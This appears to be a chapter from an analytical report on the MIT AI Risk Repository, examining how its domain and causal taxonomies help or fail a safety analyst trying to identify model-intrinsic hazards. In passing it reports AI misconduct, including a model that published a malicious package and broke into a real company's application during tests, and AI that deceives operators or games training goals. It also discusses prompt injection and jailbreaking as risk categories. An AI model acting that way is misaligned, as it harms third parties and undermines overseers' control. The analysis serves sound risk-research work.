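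These ratings are opinions, and the absolute numbers may well be too high. The experts gave each of the 24 subdomains at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses), even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. The ranking also depends on the question asked. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Still, the experts rated how bad each risk would be, which nobody did when compiling the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents the ratings on a separate page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

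### Comparing the repository with developers' warnings and real incidents

Expert opinion is one way to check what the repository emphasises. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses another, comparing the repository with what developers warn about and with what has gone wrong.

To see which risks developers report, they used model cards, the short documents people publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. In July 2024 they downloaded all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only 64,116 of them, or 14%, had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

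Of the risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others. After removing the copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards, from which OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 3,588 risks. Two of the researchers then merged similar risks by hand, leaving the 2,863 that make up the catalog.

The researchers compared the developers' risks with the 967 entries then in the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. To sort everything into the repository's seven domains, they kept the MIT team's labels for its entries and had GPT-4o label each remaining item three times, keeping the labels that came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 developer risks, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

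The table gives each domain's share. It combines the two domains that developers write about most.

| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | About 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
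| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly write about bias (44%) and technical failure (37%). Their warnings can be very specific, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). They mainly overlook misuse by other people, which accounts for more than a fifth of incidents but only 4% of developers' warnings. The card for one video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't mention that somebody might use the faces for fraud. Developers also say little about privacy.

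Effects on society make up 18% of the repository's entries but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues credit the researchers whose lists make up the repository with foresight, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news as single events. They are more critical about misuse and misinformation, which they call blind spots for researchers as well as developers. That seems a little harsh for misuse, which accounts for 17% of entries and 22% of incidents. The gap is clearer for misinformation, and clearest for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of incidents but only 5% of entries in the repository's 2025 version.

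Two of the five test cases, leaked personal data and prompt injection, fall in the privacy and security domain. The domain's two categories, privacy leaks and attacks on AI systems, each make up about 6% of the repository's entries. Among incidents, leaks made up 7% and attacks 1%. The incident data stop in January 2025, before assistants that read email and browse the web were in wide use, so attacks may well have a larger share now.

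The comparison has some weaknesses. The developers' column uses all 37,401 mentions, so a warning counts again every time someone adapts a popular model and keeps its card. Rao and colleagues did this deliberately, because the repository also contains repeats. But the incident database's editors group 4,406 media reports into 869 incidents, so it does not contain repeats in the same way. The figures are also shares of a total, so a rise in one domain lowers the others' shares even if nothing about them has changed. The comparison also gives an incident that injures nobody the same weight as one that kills someone.

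The study also gives some outside evidence about the MIT team's coding. When GPT-4o sorted the repository's own entries into the seven domains, it agreed with the team's label 83% of the time. Rao and colleagues examined the disagreements and found many of them defensible. For example, one entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The team filed it under AI system safety, while GPT-4o put it under misuse. Both labels are sensible, but the first would lead an analyst to examine the model and the second to examine its users.

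Model cards describe how a model behaves, often in useful detail, but include little about the people who will use it or try to abuse it, which is what an operator most needs to know. A company that downloads a model and identifies hazards only from the card will start with a fair list of model-intrinsic hazards and hardly any deployment hazards.

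## The repository's seven domains of risk

With 1,725 entries, the repository is too long for an analyst to read in full for every product. The MIT team's Domain Taxonomy sorts the entries by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. An analyst who wants model-intrinsic hazards would be making a mistake by filtering for only the seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The mistake is easy to make because the domain's name sounds like a list of what can be wrong with a model.

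### From six areas to seven domains

Slattery and colleagues built the domains using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers try to sort their material into an existing classification and revise the classification until everything relevant fits. They started from the 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger's group because it was widely cited, was more comprehensive than most, and had already been revised over several publications.

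The six areas of Weidinger's taxonomy are discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Three groups of the repository's entries most often did not fit these areas. The repository groups the first, attacks on AI systems, with privacy, and renames "information hazards" to "privacy and security". It adds the second, races between developers and failures of regulation, to the socioeconomic domain. The third, entries about AI systems that are unsafe, fail or have limitations, forms a new seventh domain.

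The seventh domain therefore contains the risks that did not fit into the original six areas. Discrimination, leaked personal data and false statements already belonged to those six, and they stayed there even when the source document attributed them to the model. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that any starting framework gives researchers a particular "lens", which may not match the views of the authors whose risks they sort.

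The table shows how the entries in the 2025 version were distributed. The percentages are based on the 1,409 entries that had a domain. Some don't add up because of rounding or because the team gave a few entries a domain but no subdomain.

| Domain | Share | Subdomains and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (6%); 1.2 Exposure to toxic content (8%); 1.3 Unequal performance across groups (1%) |
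| 2. Privacy and security | 12% | 2.1 Compromise of privacy (5%); 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks (7%) |
| 3. Misinformation | 4% | 3.1 False or misleading information (3%); 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem (1%) |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (6%); 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (5%); 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (5%) |
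| 5. Human-computer interaction | 7% | 5.1 Over-reliance and unsafe use (4%); 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy (3%) |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 6.1 Power centralisation (4%); 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs (3%); 6.3 Devaluation of human effort (2%); 6.4 Competitive dynamics (1%); 6.5 Governance failure (4%); 6.6 Environmental harm (4%) |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (7%); 7.2 Dangerous capabilities (4%); 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness (9%); 7.4 Lack of transparency (3%); 7.5 AI welfare and rights (under 1%); 7.6 Multi-agent risks (3%) |

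The numbers in the table follow the team's two papers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative swaps two of them on its website, so that fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons are 4.3. Because "4.2" alone in a hazard log could refer to either category, it is safer to write out the name.

The list of subdomains has also grown. The AI Incident Database, which has automatically generated labels based on the MIT taxonomy, still describes the taxonomy as having 23 subdomains. The new subdomain is probably multi-agent risks, because the MIT team's description of it relies mainly on a 2025 paper.

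### Capabilities, failures, harms and motives

In the journal article, Slattery and colleagues say in one place that the domains sort risks by their effects, and in another that they cover "hazards and harms". Neither description fits all 24 subdomains. Unfair discrimination (1.1) is a harm, while lack of robustness (7.3) is a way for a system to fail. With dangerous capabilities (7.2), the worry is that the system does something too well, which is nearly the opposite of a failure.

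The three subdomains on malicious actors differ mainly in what the actor wants, such as political influence, destruction or money. Competitive dynamics (6.4) is a condition of the market, and governance failure (6.5) is a lack of adequate rules and oversight. In AI welfare (7.5), the possible victim is the AI system.

One accident can involve several subdomains. Suppose a company racing a competitor releases a medical records tool before testing it properly (6.4). The model misreads one hospital's unusual abbreviations (7.3) and wrongly writes that a patient has no allergies (3.1). A busy doctor accepts this without checking (5.1), and the patient has a severe reaction to a drug.

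An analyst who copies the four subdomains into a hazard log will have four entries for one accident. None will be for the injury itself, because no subdomain is specifically about physical injury, although the description of false information mentions it. The entries are still useful because each marks a point where somebody could have prevented the accident. But the taxonomy doesn't show how one leads to the next, so the analyst has to work out the order.

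### Is domain 7 the list of model hazards?

One reason to use domain 7 this way is that it is about AI systems, whereas domains 4 to 6 are largely about criminals, users and the economy. It is also the largest domain, with 26% of the entries, and some of the risks in it are clearly risks of the model itself. Subdomain 7.1, for example, includes models that learn the wrong goal in training, or learn to earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 would probably go there.

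But many hazards of the same kind are in other domains. Biased decisions, toxic output, uneven performance, privacy leaks, security weaknesses and false information have six subdomains in domains 1 to 3, which together hold about 30% of the entries. Slattery and colleagues trace many of these problems to training. Models pick up abusive language from internet text and prejudices from their data, perform worse in languages with little training text, and memorise names, addresses and medical records.

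Not all of that 30% comes from the model. The description of privacy risks includes Samsung employees who accidentally gave OpenAI confidential material when they used ChatGPT for help with code, which a different model in the same chatbot would not have prevented. The security subdomain covers flaws in graphics chips and programming libraries as well as in models. Slattery and colleagues list two causes of false information that arise in different places. Noisy training data affects the weights, while sampling, the partly random choice of each next word, is a setting an operator can often adjust.

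Even if only half of the 30% concerns the model and all of domain 7 does, someone who looked only at domain 7 would still miss more than a third of the model hazards.

The second assumption is too generous, because domain 7 contains plenty that doesn't come from the model alone:

- Multi-agent risks (7.6) arise when AI systems interact. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing a path. Each might do perfectly well among its own kind.
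- AI welfare (7.5) concerns how people treat AI systems, so it is hardly a hazard of a model in the sense a safety analyst needs.
- Lack of transparency (7.4) is partly a matter of mathematics too complex to interpret, but also of companies keeping their data and methods secret. They could publish more without changing a single weight.
- Lack of robustness (7.3) includes systems that fail in conditions for which their training did not prepare them. Whether such conditions arise depends on where somebody uses the system, which makes this an interaction hazard. The subdomain also includes designers who leave out safeguards against unintended uses.
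- Dangerous capabilities (7.2) can develop in training, but a system can also gain them through tools or from a user. Taking away the tool would then remove the capability.

An analyst looking for model-intrinsic hazards therefore has to read entries from several domains and apply the substitution test to each one. The domains help the analyst find entries on a subject, but not identify which of those entries describe model-intrinsic hazards.

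### Where the five test cases fall

For each test case, the table lists the subdomain that fits best, another that a coder might have chosen, and the source of the hazard according to the earlier tests.

| Hazard | Main subdomain | Also close to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 3.1 False or misleading information | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Model |
| Leakage of memorised personal data | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Model |
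| Prompt injection | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Interaction |
| Over-reliance by users | 5.1 Over-reliance and unsafe use | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Deployment |
| Help with weapons | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Model |

None of the three model hazards falls mainly under domain 7. Filtering for that domain would probably return some entries on weapons, but few on confabulation and few or none on leaked personal data.

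All five hazards have a recognisable place in the taxonomy, which counts in its favour, but its categories are broad. Subdomain 5.1 covers both a doctor who doesn't check a summary and a lonely person who becomes attached to a chatbot, and the same safeguard is unlikely to help both.

Prompt injection is harder to place. In describing 2.2, Slattery and colleagues discuss jailbreaking, in which attackers write prompts that make a model produce unsafe output, and separately mention outside tools that an attacker might control. Prompt injection resembles both, but it needs a different remedy from jailbreaking. An operator can ban a user who keeps jailbreaking an email assistant, but prompt injections can come from anyone who emails that user, and the operator can't ban all of those people.

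Slattery and colleagues say that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors, but coders place each entry only where they consider it most relevant. For help with weapons, the choice probably depends on how the risk is worded in the source. "Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen" suggests subdomain 4.2, and "models may give step-by-step guidance on making weapons" suggests 7.2. Both sentences describe the same hazard, but a search of one subdomain would find only one of them.

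The team generally counts autonomous weapons under malicious actors because people decide to use them, although these weapons can also malfunction or escape their operators' control, as other AI systems can. An engineer worried about a drone that attacks the wrong target by mistake would naturally look in domain 7 and could miss most of the relevant entries. It therefore makes sense to search the text of the whole database for a few likely words as well as filter by subdomain.

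### The criticism from Eticas

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, by the AI auditing firm Eticas, makes the related complaint that the repository lists different kinds of thing side by side. Its examples are "dataset bias" (which it calls a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and a lack of diversity in development teams (an organisational cause).

An auditor measures the harm, uses the mechanism to decide where to look for it, and recommends changes to the cause. In a flat list, the auditor has to work out which entries are harms, mechanisms or causes. Eticas's own taxonomy lists the mechanisms for each risk. For example, a protected group can have worse outcomes because of barriers to people with disabilities, poorer service for some groups, an unequal share of jobs or credit, or a combination of disadvantages tied to, for example, race and gender.

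Eticas treats its category for leaked personal data as an exact match for the MIT privacy subdomain, but separates memorisation, in which a model reveals personal details from its training data, from disclosure, in which it reveals to one person what another entered while using the product. Eticas grades memorisation more harshly, giving its worst severity score when 30% of attempts extract the data, compared with 60% for disclosure. It reasons that people who typed in their details have some idea of the exposure, while people whose details were in the training data have none.

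Separating disclosure from memorisation also helps identify the source of the hazard. Disclosed details reach the model only through the product, but the model's behaviour affects whether it reveals them. In published benchmark results that Eticas uses, an early version of GPT-4 revealed none of the email addresses in its context when the prompt contained no examples of such a leak, but revealed them in 84% of trials when the prompt contained three. By the substitution test, disclosure looks like an interaction hazard, unlike memorisation, though both belong in subdomain 2.1.

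Eticas has an interest here, since it is presenting a rival taxonomy and sells audits based on it. Its own taxonomy also partly mixes organisational causes with harms, because its ten top-level categories include "Governance" and "Organisational Readiness" next to "Bias and Fairness". But it is fair to the MIT team. It describes the mixture as a trade-off for comprehensiveness, not as a flaw in a review of other people's lists.

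Slattery and colleagues make much the same defence. They offer the repository as a common starting point, not a definitive account, and expect people to adapt it for particular purposes. They saw early that lists of causes and lists of harms would not merge into one taxonomy, so they created two. The Domain Taxonomy still contains causes, though, because an entry that describes only a cause still has to be assigned a subject. The defence seems right for a reference work that has to accept whatever its sources contain.

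### Checking a safety policy for gaps

The domains are more useful for finding what a document leaves out. For example, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, co-written by Alexander Saeri of the MIT team, records what the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities called for on each of the 24 subdomains.

The policy prioritizes biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement. The researchers matched these to three subdomains, which are cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), governance failure (6.5) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). For competitive dynamics, AI that pursues its own goals, and lack of robustness, they found requests for some research but not for systematic evaluation. For the other 18 subdomains, they found no request for evaluation and nothing that ruled it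 out. Of the five test cases, only help with weapons falls in a subdomain that the policy singles out for evaluation.

The subdomains mix capabilities, harms and market conditions, but that matters little for this purpose. The researchers needed a broad list of subjects and only had to check whether the policy dealt with each one. They did not have to settle whether a hazard came from the model or its deployment.

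The main finding, that 21 of the 24 subdomains are not priorities for evaluation, needs careful interpretation because OpenAI wrote the policy for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It chose risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, so a problem such as poor performance in a minority language was unlikely to qualify. OpenAI also describes the policy as one part of a larger set of safety measures, so the company may address the missing risks elsewhere.

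A subdomain that does get attention can still have gaps. In subdomain 4.2, "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm", the researchers found no request to evaluate whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. A company that used the 24 subdomains as a checklist could tick this one after testing only for biological weapons. To avoid this, a reviewer should record which hazards within each subdomain the company has and has not tested for.

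## How the repository classifies causes

The domains do not separate hazards of the model from hazards of its deployment, and the MIT team's other classification, the Causal Taxonomy, does not reliably do so either. It has three categories: entity (who or what causes the risk), intent (whether they caused it on purpose) and timing (when the risk occurs). The timing values "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment" mostly show when a risk appears, not where it comes from, so an analyst who filters for "pre-deployment" will miss most hazards of the model. An early draft of the taxonomy included a category for whether a cause lay inside or outside the AI system, but the team dropped it.

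### Entity, intent and timing

Each coded entry has one value in each category. The shares in the table are from the 2025 version, in which 1,390 entries had causal codes.

| Category | Value | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 39% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 41% |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous | 20% |
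| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The source gives no clear time | 25% |

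The Entity classification depends heavily on which part of the causal chain an author describes. Suppose a hiring model rejects women because its developer trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. The coder records a human cause if the author blames the developer's choice of data, but an AI cause if the author writes that the model discriminates.

The repository can classify a risk as intentional based on the AI system's goal as well as a person's. An AI that deceives its operators to pursue its goal is therefore an intentional risk, even if no one who built it wanted it to do so.

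How a risk's timing is classified depends on what "deployment" means. The 2016 paper that Slattery and colleagues started from did not define the word, so they took it to mean that end users, and not only developers, are using the product. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an internal research model broke into a real company's application. The model presumably had no end users, so the break-in would count as pre-deployment under this narrow definition.

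An entry may be coded "other" because an author wrote too little, because the cause is neither a human nor an AI, or because more than one value applies. For example, an entry about energy use gets "other" for timing because training a model and running it both use a lot of electricity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) confirms this rule for later versions, in which one person both extracts and codes each entry. Because "other" covers all these cases, a precise description of a hazard with two causes can get the same code as a vague sentence.

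The next table combines the three categories. A dash means less than 2% of entries.

| Entity and intent | Before deployment | After deployment | Timing "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| Human, unintentional | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Human, intent "other" | – | 3% | 2% |
| AI, intentional | – | 5% | 3% |
| AI, unintentional | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| AI, intent "other" | – | 9% | 2% |
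| Entity "other", intentional | – | 2% | – |
| Entity "other", unintentional | – | 2% | 2% |
| Entity "other", intent "other" | – | 4% | 7% |

The two largest groups are deliberate misuse of a finished product by people (18%) and accidental failures of AI systems in use (15%). Accidental failures of AI systems before release make up 2%.

These shares reflect what authors write about, and they change when the team adds documents. *MIT Calls AI Risk Considerable Concern* reported that in the first version, the team classified 51% of the risks as caused by AI systems and 34% as caused by humans. After the team added 22 documents, the shares were 41% and 39%.

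### The category the team dropped

The team based the Causal Taxonomy on *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous into eight pathways, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The three external causes were people who made the system dangerous on purpose, people who did so by mistake, and the environment. The fourth cause was internal and arose in the system itself, for instance when it kept improving itself until it was dangerous. Using a finished language model to write fake news for political gain falls under the pathway "post-deployment, external, on purpose".

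Slattery and colleagues chose this paper because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. To make it usable for coding, they split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two categories, cause and intent. Their draft of "cause" had four values:

| Value | Where the risk comes from | The team's example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The AI system itself | An AI becomes superhuman by repeatedly improving itself |
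| External | Factors outside the AI system | Developers train an AI on incomplete data |
| Both | Internal and external factors | Developers program an AI to seek independence, and it starts improving itself |
| Unclear | The source does not link it to either | "AI becomes dangerous" |

Three of the authors tried the draft on a set of risks and found it unclear how much "cause" covered, because it seemed to include intent and timing as well. The codes they had assigned mostly matched whoever was acting in the description, either an AI or a human, so they replaced "cause" with "actor".

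Two coders then tested the new version and cut every category to three values, merging "both" and "unclear" into "other". Earlier, "other" and "ambiguous" had been separate values for the actor, partly because one of the source documents mentioned aliens. Finally, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity".

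Each of these changes was sensible, because a coder can usually tell from a sentence who is acting but often can't tell where the underlying flaw is. But the flaw can lie somewhere other than with the actor. In a prompt injection, the attacker acts, while the weakness that makes the attack work is in the model and in a product that lets the model read strangers' text. Coding the entity as "Human" is correct but doesn't identify what an engineer needs to repair.

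The loss is smaller than it appears, though, because the draft did not separate model from deployment either. It counted incomplete training data as an external cause, even though the resulting flaw is in the weights and carries over to every product built on them. "Internal" meant something closer to "the AI did this of its own accord", so separating model hazards from deployment hazards would have required new definitions.

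The draft had one useful feature that the final taxonomy lacks, a separate value for "both", which interaction hazards need. In the final taxonomy, the coder must either pick one side or choose "other", which also includes all the entries whose authors were unclear.

### Why "pre-deployment" does not mean "in the model"

The case against using timing to find model-intrinsic hazards has four premises:

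1. A model-intrinsic hazard comes from a property of the trained model, which the model usually acquires in training, before end users have the product.
2. The property often does no harm until people use the product.
3. Timing records when an author presents the risk as occurring, not when its source arose.
4. Authors of risk lists mostly describe what happens once people are using AI.
5. Therefore coders will label most model-intrinsic hazards "post-deployment", and a filter for "pre-deployment" will miss them.

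The entries on false or misleading information fit this conclusion well. AI is listed as the cause in 90% of them, which suggests that authors see the problem as coming from the AI, yet 85% are post-deployment and only 5% are pre-deployment. The subdomain has only about 40 entries, so each one shifts the figures by more than two percentage points, but the gap is far too wide for a few entries to explain.

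Other subdomains show the same pattern. Models learn abusive language from their training text, but 88% of the entries on toxic content are classified as post-deployment and 6% as pre-deployment. The figures are 61% and 18% for unfair discrimination, and 50% and 24% for lack of capability or robustness.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because the team has described its categories inconsistently. One of its examples of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which sounds like an origin. The abstract of the 2026 journal article says that the Causal Taxonomy classifies risks "by their origins". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) likewise describes the taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle that "the harm stems from". Some coders may well have sometimes recorded origins.

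If they had usually done so, however, most entries on false information would be pre-deployment. Slattery and colleagues also suggest using the filter to separate sources about training AI on toxic content from sources about AI that shows toxic content to users. These are an earlier and a later stage of one hazard, so the filter can separate them only if the timing code follows the stage each author describes.

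Filtering for pre-deployment entries also returns hazards that have little to do with any model. Governance failure is the only subdomain in which pre-deployment is the most common timing, at 41%, and its entries are about inadequate laws and oversight. An analyst who treated the pre-deployment entries as a list of model flaws would wrongly include these legal and oversight problems and miss most of the entries on false output.

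### A better filter and what it misses

Filtering by entity and intent together works better. Many model-intrinsic hazards involve an AI system doing something nobody wanted, so the natural filter is AI-caused and unintentional. About 21% of the coded entries, or roughly 290, qualify. The table shows the share of each subdomain's entries that the filter includes and the largest group it leaves out.

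| Subdomain | AI-caused and unintentional | Largest group left out |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 66% | AI-caused, intent "other" (20%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 64% | Human-caused, unintentional (9%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 48% | Human-caused, unintentional (16%) |
| Environmental harm | 40% | Human-caused, unintentional (17%) |
| Compromise of privacy | 39% | AI-caused, intent "other" (17%) |
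| Exposure to toxic content | 21% | AI-caused, intent "other" (55%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 9% | AI-caused, intentional (67%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | AI-caused, intentional (49%) |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 6% | Human-caused, intentional (67%) |

The filter works well for false information and discrimination but poorly for security, where 77% of the entries are classified as human-caused because the attacker is human. That classification is useful to someone investigating the attack, but it leaves out the weakness in the system that someone trying to prevent another attack needs to know about.

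Almost all entries on dangerous capabilities (91%) are AI-caused, but 69% of them are classified as intentional, because they describe AI systems that deceive or manipulate people in pursuit of a goal. The filter therefore drops most of a subdomain that experts in the Delphi study rated among the most severe. It also drops most entries on AI that pursues its own goals, which describe some of the clearest flaws that training can put into a model.

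Intent can be hard to judge even when much is known about a case. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on purpose, but in its reasoning it treated the systems it was attacking as simulated. Someone classifying the case could reasonably call the harm to real systems intentional or unintentional.

Few people who write about toxic content, such as a chatbot insulting its users, discuss whether it was intentional, so 64% of these entries have "other" for intent.

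The filter also lets in some entries an analyst would not want. For example, 40% of the entries on environmental harm are classified as AI-caused and unintentional, although this harm comes largely from data centres' energy use and hardware manufacturing rather than from anything a model has learned.

Filtering for all AI-caused entries, whatever the intent, brings back most of those on dangerous capabilities, toxic content and AI that pursues its own goals. But it doubles the number of entries to read, to about 570, and still finds only 6% of those on security. It also leaves out flaws that an author blames on developers, since the team gives "choosing poor training data" as an example of a human cause. For a safety analyst who has the time, the wider filter is probably better, with a separate search for security.

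### The five test cases

The table gives the most common value in each category for each test case's main subdomain. The figures cover the whole subdomain, so they include related hazards. "Found" is the share of entries that are both AI-caused and unintentional.

| Hazard | Entity | Intent | Timing | Found | Source of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | AI (90%) | Unintentional (71%) | Post (85%) | 66% | Model |
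| Leakage of memorised personal data | AI (58%) | Unintentional (53%) | Post (61%) | 39% | Model |
| Prompt injection | Human (77%) | Intentional (73%) | Post (58%) | 6% | Interaction |
| Over-reliance by users | Human (45%) | Unintentional (61%) | Post (94%) | 4% | Deployment |
| Help with weapons | Human (76%) | Intentional (85%) | Post (88%) | 1% | Model |

Timing does not help here, because "post-deployment" is the most common value for all five. Filtering by entity and intent works better. It finds most entries in the category that covers confabulation and correctly excludes nearly all of those on over-reliance. It finds fewer than half of the privacy entries, but some of these concern surveillance or deliberate attacks, so the filter may find a larger share of the entries on memorised data.

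The classification clearly fails for AI help with weapons. Authors usually write about the terrorist, so the entity is human and the intent is obvious. When coders file an entry under dangerous capabilities instead, the entity is nearly always AI, so the recorded cause can change from human to AI even though the hazard is the same.

Neither "human" nor "AI" fully describes the cause of prompt injection. About 16% of the security entries have "other" as the entity. Some of these may describe hazards with several causes, but an analyst can't identify which ones from the code alone.

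Over-reliance is the most divided of the five by causal entity. Humans are the cause in 45% of its entries, AI in 22%, and "other" in 33%. This makes sense because careless users and fluent models both contribute.

### The case for coding what the author wrote

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the two weaknesses already mentioned, that wording can shift blame to the AI and that causes are listed alongside the harms they lead to. They also note that many entries present a risk as being about AI when reducing it would require a person to do something differently, for example in design or governance. They suggest that several stages might represent timing better than two.

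There is still a good case for coding the text as written, and not only because readers can check it. To record the true source of each hazard, a coder would need to work out what happens when the model or the deployment changes, often from a sentence or two that describes neither. The roughly 1,400 classifications would then be guesses that readers could mistake for data.

The team also wanted to learn how the literature presents risks, so they treated disagreement between authors as a finding. Authors nearly always attribute false information to AI, but they attribute privacy risks to AI in only 58% of the entries on privacy. Slattery and colleagues take this as a sign that the literature has no consistent view of who is responsible for privacy risks. The coders would have hidden this disagreement if they had corrected what each author wrote.

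This defence works for a map of what people have written. It works less well once the team tells readers that the taxonomy classifies risks by their origins, because a safety analyst will take that literally.

*Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, shows what a version based on origins could look like. It keeps the three categories but defines timing as the stage where a risk originates: development, deployment or usage. Flaws from training and gaps in the data belong to development, a mismatch between a model's output and local conditions belongs to deployment, and over-reliance and malicious use belong to usage. Confabulation and memorised data would go under development, which is much closer to what an analyst needs.

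Even so, help with weapons would probably go under usage, because the user is malicious. *Astra* also names "the AI system" as the cause when a product fails because of poor localisation, so that label can cover the product as well as the model. In any case, origin is only a guide to whether a hazard would persist in another deployment.

Some of the repository's sources make a similar distinction. Version 4 added a survey by Wang and colleagues that, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, divides the risks of language models into inherent risks, such as privacy leaks and hallucinations, and malicious use, such as jailbreaking. An analyst can see this division in the survey's rows, but the database has no column that applies it to risks from other sources.

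### The same categories applied to incidents

Lists of possible risks are often vague about causes, so it helps to apply the categories to events that have happened. A language model assigned causal labels to 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The table compares these labels with the repository's.

| Value | Repository entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused | 41% | 71% |
| Human-caused | 39% | 28% |
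| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |

For incidents, "Other" falls to about 1% in each category. An incident report usually covers who did what and when, whereas a list can include "bias" without those details. In this respect, the categories suit incidents better than they suit the repository.

Timing, however, becomes nearly useless for distinguishing incidents. People report an incident when something has gone wrong in the world, usually after release, so almost every incident is classified as post-deployment. An incident caused by a flaw from training would get the same label as one caused by a flaw in the product's access rules.

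The MIT AI Risk Initiative separately tracks the same incidents. Its *Incident Overview* classifies about half of them as intentional and 2% as pre-deployment. According to the Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the intentional share has been rising, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Deepfakes and scams would explain much of that rise. But reporting is voluntary, so growing public interest in deepfakes could also contribute.

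### How reliable are the labels?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested the tracker's labels in a pilot study published in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and independently classified each incident, using the same instructions as the models. Each reviewer rated every incident on three causal categories, for a total of 30 causal ratings. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers compared with the labels from eight language models.

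The Causal Taxonomy was the easiest of the five classifications in the study. Every model matched the final labels more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. Across all five classifications, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. For the causal categories, the researchers counted exact matches and did not correct for chance. Since about 97% of incidents are post-deployment, a model that always answered "post-deployment" would get nearly every timing label right. The comparison may also have favoured the models, because they were scored against labels that two people had discussed, while the human score came from comparing two first attempts at labelling.

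Agreement between coders also does not show that a label identifies the source of a hazard. Two careful coders could agree every time that a false statement appeared after deployment, and an engineer would still not know whether to look for the cause in the model's weights or in the product.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, measured agreement between coders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When coders decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, pairs of humans scored between 0.43 and 0.72, and a language model paired with a human scored between 0.64 and 0.88. The study used the 24 subdomains rather than the causal categories, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, if people agree only moderately on whether a passage mentions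 a risk, they may well disagree more about its cause.

Another project, *RiskNet* (2026), applies the three causal categories to incidents in the news but omits "other", so each incident gets one of eight combinations, such as "human, intentional, post-deployment". This probably loses little information, because those incidents rarely need "other". Omitting it from the repository would mean assigning an intent to nearly a third of the coded entries when their sources never stated one.

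### Laws and other governance documents

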